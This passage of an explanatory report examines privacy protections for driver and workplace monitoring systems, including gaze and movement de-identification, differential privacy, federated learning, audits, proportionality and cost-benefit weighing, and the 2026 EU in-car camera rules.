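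The identification rates would probably be lower if the software had to recognise people on a different day. All the recordings of a person came from one session, and the software could identify people 95.5% of the time from just six simple measurements of the eye's position and the image's brightness. It may have partly been recognising the fit of the headset or the lighting.

### Sensors that capture less

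A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, a radar measures reflected radio waves, and a thermal camera records heat. Any of them could help a robot keep its distance from a worker without taking an ordinary picture of the worker's face. They are much less suited to a distraction warning, which depends on seeing the eyes.

These sensors can also reveal private information. Software has identified people from the joint positions that a depth camera provides. Radar can pick up breathing and heartbeat, and a thermal camera may show a fever, so a sensor that hides the face can reveal more about a person's health than one that shows it.

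Event cameras record only changes in brightness, separately for each pixel and with timing accurate to microseconds. The raw data look like scattered dots, but neural networks can turn them back into images. *Event-based Solutions for Human-centered Applications* (2025) describes how this undermined the assumption that the data inherently protect privacy. *EventFace* (2026) describes software that recognises faces directly from the raw data.

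The software in *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams* (Müller, Kocsis and Stache, 2026) reconstructs an image from the events, replaces the face with that of a person who doesn't exist, and converts the result back into events. A face recogniser gave two recordings of the same person an average similarity of 0.71, but only 0.12 after the swap. Head direction changed by an average of 3.3 degrees, and a face detector still found every face it had found before, though subtle movements around the mouth sometimes disappeared.

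The swap protects only the face, not the person's build or way of moving. The device also has to reconstruct a recognisable picture before replacing it, so people still depend on the device to delete that picture.

A lensless camera replaces the lens with a patterned layer that turns the scene into a blur no human can read. Vimalkanth and Mitra simulated one, and their software still identified people 96.7% of the time. They assumed every camera used the same known pattern. A secret pattern that differed between cameras might offer more protection, but they didn't test this.

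### Changing the recorded movements

Many systems replace images of people with the positions of their joints over time. These positions also identify people, so in *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a network to shift the joints slightly in each frame, taking the preceding frames into account. The training rewards shifts that keep the action recognisable but make the person harder to identify.

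Researchers compared several methods on the same recordings of 40 people. For each method, they trained new software on the altered data to recognise actions and to identify people.

| Treatment of the body outlines | Actions recognised | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Shifting joints one frame at a time (Moon and colleagues) | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Shifting joints using earlier frames (Carr and colleagues) | 83.9% | 43.4% |
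| Transferring the movement to another person's body proportions | 55.4% | 12.2% |

Accuracy fell with each increase in protection. The transfer method also needs the complete recording, so it can't work live. Even 43.4% is an underestimate of the risk, since a stronger attacker identified people 49.3% of the time, about twenty times the rate of random guessing.

The method protects people much less when the attacker knows about it. Software trained only on the original outlines identified 10.4% of people after the shifts, so testing with that software alone would have made the method look far safer than it is. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on protecting movement data and found that 26 had tested only attackers unaware of the protection and five had tested both aware and unaware attackers.

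Existing action-recognition software also failed on the shifted outlines, recognising only 37% of actions until Carr and colleagues retrained it. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) notes more generally that data can keep a lot of information and still not be useful in practice. Moving joints to protect privacy also makes them a poor basis for calculating a safe distance, because a robot needs to know where a hand really is.

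The assembly robot doesn't need such shifts, because it uses only the right wrist and can discard the other joints without altering the wrist data. Simpler distortions, such as random noise and a lower frame rate, did little to prevent identification in the VR recordings discussed earlier. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) explains that noise also makes movements jittery and that a lower frame rate can misrepresent fast ones, such as a sudden reach.

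Gaze recordings seem easier to protect. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) describes a network that compresses a short stretch of gaze, adds noise to the result and rebuilds a plausible path for the eyes. Identification accuracy among 105 people fell from 81.9% to 34.3% with compression alone, and to 10.5% with the most noise, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The software used to identify people had been trained on the protected data.

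The study measured usefulness by predicting where the eyes would be 60 milliseconds later. The average error fell from 1.82 to 1.41 degrees because predictions improved for fast eye movements, though they got slightly worse when the eyes were nearly still. The method doesn't protect the timing of eye movements, which probably partly explains why people could still sometimes be identified. It also blurs brief movements, which could matter for a driver monitor that has to register short glances. The study didn't test that use.

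### Noise with a guarantee

All these results depend on the attackers that researchers happened to try. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. A program M that adds random noise to data satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

for every possible set of outputs O and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in only one person's data. Whatever comes out must be almost as likely with somebody else's data in place of yours. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" is, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

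The output can multiply the odds of any claim about a person's data by at most e^ε. If someone has a 10% chance of being ill, an output with an ε of 0.1 can raise that to 11% at most. With an ε of 1 the limit is 23%, and with an ε of 4 it is 86%. The ε values of separate outputs add up, so ten outputs with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 10.

Differential privacy works well for statistics about many people, such as how often drivers in a fleet look at their phones, but poorly for alarms, because an alarm about one driver has to depend on that driver's data. With a privacy-loss limit (ε) of 1, a drowsiness alarm that was equally accurate for drowsy and alert drivers could be right at most 73% of the time. Raising ε to 4 would allow 98%, but every further decision about the same driver would add to the total privacy loss.

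Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, had 20 people read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a VR headset. They summarised the eye movements in 52 measures, each covering 30 seconds, and added noise. With an ε of 15, software identified the reader 6.4% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance, but still identified the type of document about 70% of the time.

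The formula contributed little to that success, since e^15 is more than 3 million. The readers were protected because one type of software, trained on noise-free data, failed to identify them. A 30-second summary would also be too slow for a warning needed after 3.5 seconds.

Adding noise to the raw gaze signal works less well. Steil and colleagues point out that an attacker could smooth it away. *Differential Privacy for Eye Tracking with Temporal Correlations* (2020) traces this to standard methods, which assume that measurements at different times are independent, even though where the eyes are now depends on where they were a moment ago. *PrivateGaze* (2024) found that adding noise to face images protected people well when ε was small, but made estimates of their gaze much worse. According to the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), noise is reasonable for analysing stored data,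 but one real-time method was tested live on only 11 people.

Combining noise with local processing looks more promising. *Privatar* (2026) describes a VR system that sends part of the work of drawing a user's avatar to another computer. The system keeps the base component of the data on the headset and adds noise to the rest, with the amount set by a limit on mutual information. Attackers then did no better than random guessing, and the avatar's measured error rose by 8.3%.

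### Training without pooling the recordings

Companies usually improve their software by collecting recordings from many people. In federated learning, each car or headset trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes to the model to a server. The server combines the changes and returns an improved version.

Federated training often loses almost no accuracy compared with training on pooled data. In *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025), it reached 69.4% on one set of recordings and 85.2% on another, compared with 70.0% and 84.9% for pooled data. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) reports similarly close results for recognising drowsy and distracted drivers.

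But attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original images from the changes, because the changes come from the recordings. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds noise, a method called differential privacy, and encrypts the largest changes. Its software sorts pictures of drivers into ten categories, such as texting, drinking and safe driving. Accuracy was 93.8% without protection, 80.0% with noise, and 82.2% with noise and encryption.

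Gül and colleagues got a very weak privacy guarantee in return for this loss. They set the noise for an ε of 4 in a single round of training, but 120 rounds brought the total to about 49. The guarantee weakens exponentially as ε grows, and e^49 is a 22-digit number. The noise may still hinder real attackers. They tested how interception and sabotage affected the model's accuracy, but did not test how much an eavesdropper could learn about the drivers. They also simulated all six participants on one computer.

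Federated learning also changes only how the model learns. The camera in each car still films every trip.

### What can outsiders check?

An engineer who takes a car apart can see how many cameras it has, how sharp they are and whether there is a microphone. Someone who records the car's network traffic can measure how much data it sends, so continuous video would be hard to hide. But a weekly distraction score takes only a few bytes and could easily go unnoticed in encrypted traffic.

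Other promises depend on trusting the maker: that the software deletes every image, that no copy stays in a log, and that the next update won't change this. The European spot check doesn't test whether a distraction warning system keeps its data in a closed loop.

People who don't trust the maker need protection that acts before the sensor records anything, such as obscuring an eye-tracking sensor. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on protection, and only 3 took this approach. A driver who covers the camera also disables the warnings that depend on it, so a safety system needs a limit that blocks only the data it doesn't need.

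Claims about differential privacy need checking too. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a vendor may promise that its software makes re-identifying anyone impossible, and a lack of standards makes such promises hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) warns of "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. A transit agency or fleet owner should at least ask what the value of ε is, whether it covers a single frame or a person's whole history, and how quickly it adds up.

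An auditor with access to the system could do more. Vimalkanth and Mitra recommend listing every point where data pass from one party or component to another, and measuring what an attacker could learn at each. In their tests, an attacker could identify people 62.1% of the time from the difference between the exact gaze direction and its rounded version, a value that a designer might log without much thought. An audit would also need attackers trained on the protected data, recordings from different days, and tests for secrets other than identity, such as illness. These attacks can prove that a system leaks, but they can't rule out a leak, because a different attack might succeed.

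Hardware can reduce the need for trust. A camera chip could work out which part of the cabin the driver is looking at without having any connection that could transmit an image. An auditor could inspect the design once, and no later update could release the images. A less drastic option is remote attestation, in which a secure chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in the car. An outside body can then check whether the fingerprint matches the version it approved. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, and everyone has to trust the maker of the chip.

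A chip that can't release images is also harder to correct. After the San Antonio crash, Ford could have changed how the car adds up glances without altering such a chip. But if the chip misclassified a glance at a phone on the steering wheel as a glance at the road, as the system in the Philadelphia car may have done, the carmaker might have to replace the chip.

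## How should the safety gained be weighed against the intrusion?

Even if a camera's chip never releases an image, the driver is still being monitored, so someone has to decide whether the safety gained is worth the remaining intrusion. European courts and data protection authorities use a proportionality test, and a measure must pass every step. Economists prefer to add up the expected gains and losses in money. A camera that doesn't work fails under both methods, but the two can give different results for one that works moderately well.

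### The proportionality test

A court first confirms that the measure has a legitimate aim, which is rarely in doubt when the aim is to prevent injuries. It then checks that the measure works, that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and that the gain justifies the intrusion on rights.

Whether a safety measure works can depend on where it is used. The Flemish data protection authority wants officials to prove that a road has a speeding problem before they install average-speed cameras there, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish Data protection group call for transparent use of number plate recognition*. A truck company could likewise check its own crash records before installing drowsiness cameras. If most of its crashes happen while drivers reverse in the yard at midday, even a very accurate camera will prevent few of them.

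The search for a less intrusive measure can begin with the data the system collects. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, gives the example of an employer that uses AI to limit the number of people in a building. The employer should ask whether it can do this without identifying workers or collecting data about each one.

A system that tracked only a driver's head would be less intrusive than one that tracks the eyes, but it would be worse at detecting distraction. Euro NCAP (2024) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. Head tracking alone would miss a lizard-style glance at a phone.

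Some alternatives, such as roadside alcohol checks, require no monitoring by the car. ETSC's *Progress on drink-driving stuck in neutral, while police checks decline* (2026) reports that European police are doing fewer of these checks. Alcohol-related deaths fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024 in the 21 EU countries with consistent data, the same rate as other road deaths. These figures don't show that more checks would have saved lives. But if a government cut back on checks and then required alcohol sensors in every car, it would be comparing the sensors with an alternative it had weakened.

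The words "equally well" make this step easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose another measure prevents 80% as many crashes as a camera, with almost no intrusion. The camera still counts as necessary, because nothing else prevents as many crashes. The decision then depends on the final step, where judges have no common unit for comparing crashes with privacy and may disagree even if they accept the same facts.

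American law has a looser counterpart for public employers. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a police department to read an officer's messages on a work pager. According to *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026), the employer had a legitimate reason for the search, which was "not excessively intrusive" in light of that reason. The court did not require the employer to use the least intrusive method.

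### A break-even price for privacy

An expected-value calculation measures the safety gained and the intrusion in the same unit. It also shows that the intrusion harms everyone under observation, while only the accidents prevented count as a gain.

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 drivers that has two serious crashes a year, each costing $1 million. Monitoring prevents a quarter of them, which saves $500,000 a year, or $500 per driver. Equipment and false alarms cost $200 per driver a year. The most that the rest of the intrusion can cost the average driver before monitoring does more harm than good is therefore:

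(share prevented × crashes × cost per crash ÷ drivers) − equipment and false alarms = $500 − $200 = $300

A driver who works 250 shifts a year would reach that limit at $1.20 a shift. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the average driver's loss of privacy, control over the data and freedom of behaviour amounts to less than that.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring prevents only 10% of crashes, the savings just cover the equipment and false alarms, so even a trivial intrusion would make monitoring not worthwhile. If each crash costs $2 million, the limit rises to $800. If there is one crash a year instead of two, the limit falls to $50. The same camera might therefore make sense for long-haul trucks but not for vans that rarely crash.

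The cost of the intrusion is the hardest number to estimate. Drivers may be willing to pay much less to get rid of the camera than they would demand to accept it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap the cards. About half of those given the anonymous card kept it, forgoing the extra $2, but only about one in ten of those given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

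If the fleet's drivers would pay $150 to remove the camera but want $600 to accept it, the safety gained outweighs the intrusion at the first figure but not at the second. Which figure to use depends on whether drivers have a right to an unwatched cab, and the calculation can't settle that.

### Cheaper alternatives and reuse of the data

Suppose the company could instead change its schedules so that nobody drives at the end of a long night shift. This would cost $100 per driver and prevent 15% of crashes without monitoring anyone.

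| Option | Savings per driver | Cost per driver | Left before counting intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| New schedule alone | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Both, if cameras prevent a quarter of the remaining crashes | $725 | $300 | $425 |
| Both, if the schedule prevents only crashes that cameras would also have prevented | $500 | $300 | $200 |

If the company has to choose between cameras and the new schedule, cameras are the better choice only if the intrusion costs the average driver less than $100. If it can do both, the value of adding cameras depends on whether the two measures prevent the same crashes. Adding cameras is worth up to $225 per driver if they prevent a quarter of the crashes that remain under the new schedule, but nothing if both measures mainly help the same tired drivers. A strict necessity test would leave out much of this comparison, because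 the schedule alone prevents fewer crashes than the cameras and so wouldn't count as an equally good alternative.

Reuse of the data can also make the intrusion outweigh the safety gained. Suppose the intrusion costs the average driver $150, which is $150 below the limit of $300. If there is also a 10% chance each year that a driver's recordings reach an insurer and cost that driver $2,000, the expected loss of $200 raises the total to $350, which is above the limit. The total would stay within the limit only if that chance were 7.5% or less.

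An economist might object that a higher premium is partly a transfer, because the insurer gains what the driver loses and may lower other people's premiums. Counting everyone's gains and losses would make reuse look less harmful. The drivers, who accepted a camera to prevent crashes, would still lose an average of $200 a year.

### Who pays and who gains

An average can also hide a large loss for a few people. If the intrusion costs 900 of the drivers $100 each, and costs the other 100 drivers $1,500 each because they sleep in their cabs, the average is $240 and monitoring passes. After paying for the system, the company could compensate every driver in full and still have $60,000 left, but the calculation doesn't require it to. If the company would otherwise have paid for the crashes, it gains $300 per driver however much the drivers dislike the cameras.

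Monitoring also brings gains and losses to people outside the fleet. CBT News, a car industry outlet, argues that Europe's rules guarantee camera makers a market while car buyers pay for the equipment and lose privacy. That is a fair point about who profits, but it omits the pedestrians and other drivers whom a distracted driver might hit. They can't protect themselves by watching the road, so society has a stronger reason to monitor a truck driver than to monitor someone whose mistakes endanger only themselves.

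Some critics reject putting any price on the intrusion. Katsabian argues in *Watching the Clock* (2025) that privacy and dignity at work are rights that employees can't waive, and that workers' representatives should take part in decisions about surveillance. On this view, a company couldn't justify using gaze data to find out which workers are ill or likely to join a union, even if it paid them well and they agreed.

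Nobody can weaken an absolute rule with an optimistic estimate of the benefits, but such a rule also blocks uses that would prevent serious harm. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work is not absolute, since it has medical and safety exceptions.

### Judging surveillance by its purpose

*Do we need watchful eyes on our workers?* (Sebastian, Ehinger and Miller, 2025) proposes an ethical framework for computer vision at work, based on intent and priority. Organisations use cameras for productivity, safety and security. The paper treats them separately from software that monitors emails and other electronic communication, because cameras capture highly detailed visual and personal information about workers.

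Considering the purpose of monitoring distinguishes between different uses of the same equipment. For example, an employer could use the assembly robot's cameras to protect a worker's hand or to time the worker's output, and only the first use is for safety.

When an employer wants several benefits from monitoring, the acceptable intrusion depends on which benefits it gives priority. If monitoring the hypothetical fleet also produced $400 of extra work per driver, a plain expected-value calculation would raise the acceptable intrusion from $300 to $700, although nobody would be any safer. A company that had installed the cameras for safety and gave safety priority would leave out the $400 and keep the limit at $300.

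Intent is hard to judge because an employer can easily state a good purpose and later change it. Big Brother Watch (2024), a British civil liberties group, lists employee safety among the justifications for growing surveillance at work and argues that employers effectively sideline workers' privacy and dignity. CAIDE's *The Slippery Slope to Function Creep* discusses health and safety tools that employers use to monitor performance. A stated purpose therefore protects workers much better if a contract or law holds the employer to it.

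### The 2026 dispute over cameras in cars

In July 2026, the European Commission presented the distraction warning as one of several "life-saving systems" and didn't mention privacy in its announcement. The Commission also hopes the new requirements will encourage people to adopt advanced driver assistance.

The safety benefit of driver monitoring is easy to overstate. The European Commission estimates that the full package of vehicle safety measures would save 25,000 lives by 2038 and prevent at least 140,000 serious injuries, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. The package includes automatic emergency braking, which doesn't require a camera aimed at the driver, but Carscoops credits driver monitoring with saving all 25,000 lives.

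Under a proportionality test, only the camera's own share of those lives can justify it. If that share were a tenth, the camera would save 2,500 lives. Carscoops puts the number of vehicles affected at about 15 million a year, or roughly 170 million by 2038. The camera would then save one life for about every 70,000 cars fitted with it and prevent one serious injury for about every 12,000. The tenth is only an assumption, used here to illustrate how many people would be watched for each life saved.

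Data protection authorities distinguish between the required camera and any further use of the data. The European Data Protection Board (2026) says companies can't make consent to data collection part of the contract to buy or lease a car, so someone who refuses must still be able to buy and drive it. The distraction warning remains compulsory.

Safety researchers see clear value in a warning that can bring a driver's attention back in time, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*. Road-safety groups also want carmakers and governments to be more open. Avenoso (2026), who runs the European Transport Safety Council, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's systems for transparency and accountability haven't kept up with vehicle software. That article is about cars that can steer and overtake by themselves,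 but the public also has little data on how often distraction cameras are wrong.

Civil libertarians doubt that the privacy rules will hold. Elizabeth Nolan Brown writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that it isn't clear how the EU will enforce the closed loop, and that critics fear the warnings will themselves distract drivers. She also worries about the American impaired-driving mandate, which would go further than a warning. *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn't Far Behind* (Ismail, 2026) also distinguishes requiring a closed loop from enforcing one.

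This objection has some merit, because the official spot check doesn't cover data handling and, according to privacy advocates cited by Carscoops, regulators have set up no independent audits. Carscoops also repeats a third-hand report, from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on external servers. Even if the report is right, it may concern features other than the distraction warning, and the closed-loop rule doesn't apply to those features. An audit could establish which data leave the car and why.

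Carmakers had their own reasons to adopt the technology before the law required it. In 2022, Volvo Cars announced in *Your Volvo car will understand you when you’re not at your best* that a system monitoring the driver's state would be standard in the EX90. Volvo argued that to reach zero collisions, cars must understand their drivers as well as the road.

Carmakers have also made different choices about privacy. According to Consumer Reports, the camera in General Motors' Super Cruise signals to the rest of the vehicle only whether the driver is looking at the road. Subaru's DriverFocus can also recognise the driver's face. A buyer who wants attention warnings without being identified therefore has reason to prefer GM's design, and its existence makes it harder to argue that monitoring attention requires identifying the driver.

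Drivers complain mostly about false alarms and cost. Euro Weekly News' *A major change on July 7* (2026) points out that the customer usually pays for safety equipment. People who object to the camera can keep their current car, since the rules apply only to vehicles first registered after 7 July 2026, according to the Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring. That option will become less useful as older cars wear out. However, most of the Subaru owners surveyed in the United States left their system on.

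### Conditions for using a system

A regulator, employer or union can also accept monitoring on conditions that make it less intrusive. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario draws several such conditions from recent laws, including limits on the data and their purpose, transparency about algorithms, strong enforcement and protection for union activities.

**Time limits.** Meta began extensively monitoring employees' computer use in April 2026 to train AI agents. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) reports that Meta introduced limits such as 30-minute breaks from surveillance after employees objected. A half-hour break wouldn't suit a drowsiness camera on a motorway, but the camera can switch off when the truck is parked, as ATRI recommends. A robot's cameras can likewise switch off when the robot has no power.

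A ban on disciplinary use, like the one in the UPS contract, may make monitoring less effective. If it reduced the share of crashes prevented in the hypothetical fleet from 25% to 20%, the savings would fall by $100 per driver. The ban would still be worth having if it reduced the cost of the intrusion by more than $100 per driver. It would also need to cover bonuses and shift assignments, or managers could use those to punish drivers.

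A company could publish the number of alarms per 1,000 hours of driving and the share that were correct, with separate figures for groups such as people who wear glasses. Someone has to review recordings to produce these figures, which is itself an intrusion, but a random sample of 400 alarms is enough to estimate the share of correct ones to within about five percentage points. Missed cases are harder to count, but the company could count them in a test with paid volunteers instead of reviewing more recordings of the whole workforce.

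*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* treats introducing new technology at work as a social experiment that needs ethical guidelines. An experiment should have an end date and a result that would count as failure. An employer could agree in advance to remove the cameras unless there is good evidence that they prevent at least 10% of crashes. At that rate, the hypothetical fleet's savings cover the cost of the equipment and false alarms.

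One fleet could hardly ever produce that evidence from its own crashes. A fleet that averages two serious crashes a year has about a 14% chance of going a year without one by luck. If monitoring prevented a quarter of crashes, that chance would rise only to about 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the fleet would need more than a century of records each from before and after the cameras were installed.

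About a hundred such fleets could gather the same amount of data in a little over a year on each side. They could also install the cameras at randomly chosen depots first and compare those depots with the rest, so that better weather or new trucks wouldn't distort the result. A company that can't join such a study could measure risky driving instead, but it would need to measure it without the cameras being tested, since the depots without them would have no camera data.

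The agreement should also require the company to remove the cameras unless it can keep showing that they help, because inconclusive results would leave them in place if drivers had to prove that they don't. The purchase contract should end when the trial does, since a company that has signed a five-year contract with a camera vendor has a reason to ignore the results of a one-year trial. Carmakers can't easily take cameras out of millions of cars already on the road, but the EU could stop requiring them in new cars and let owners of existing cars switch theirs off permanently.
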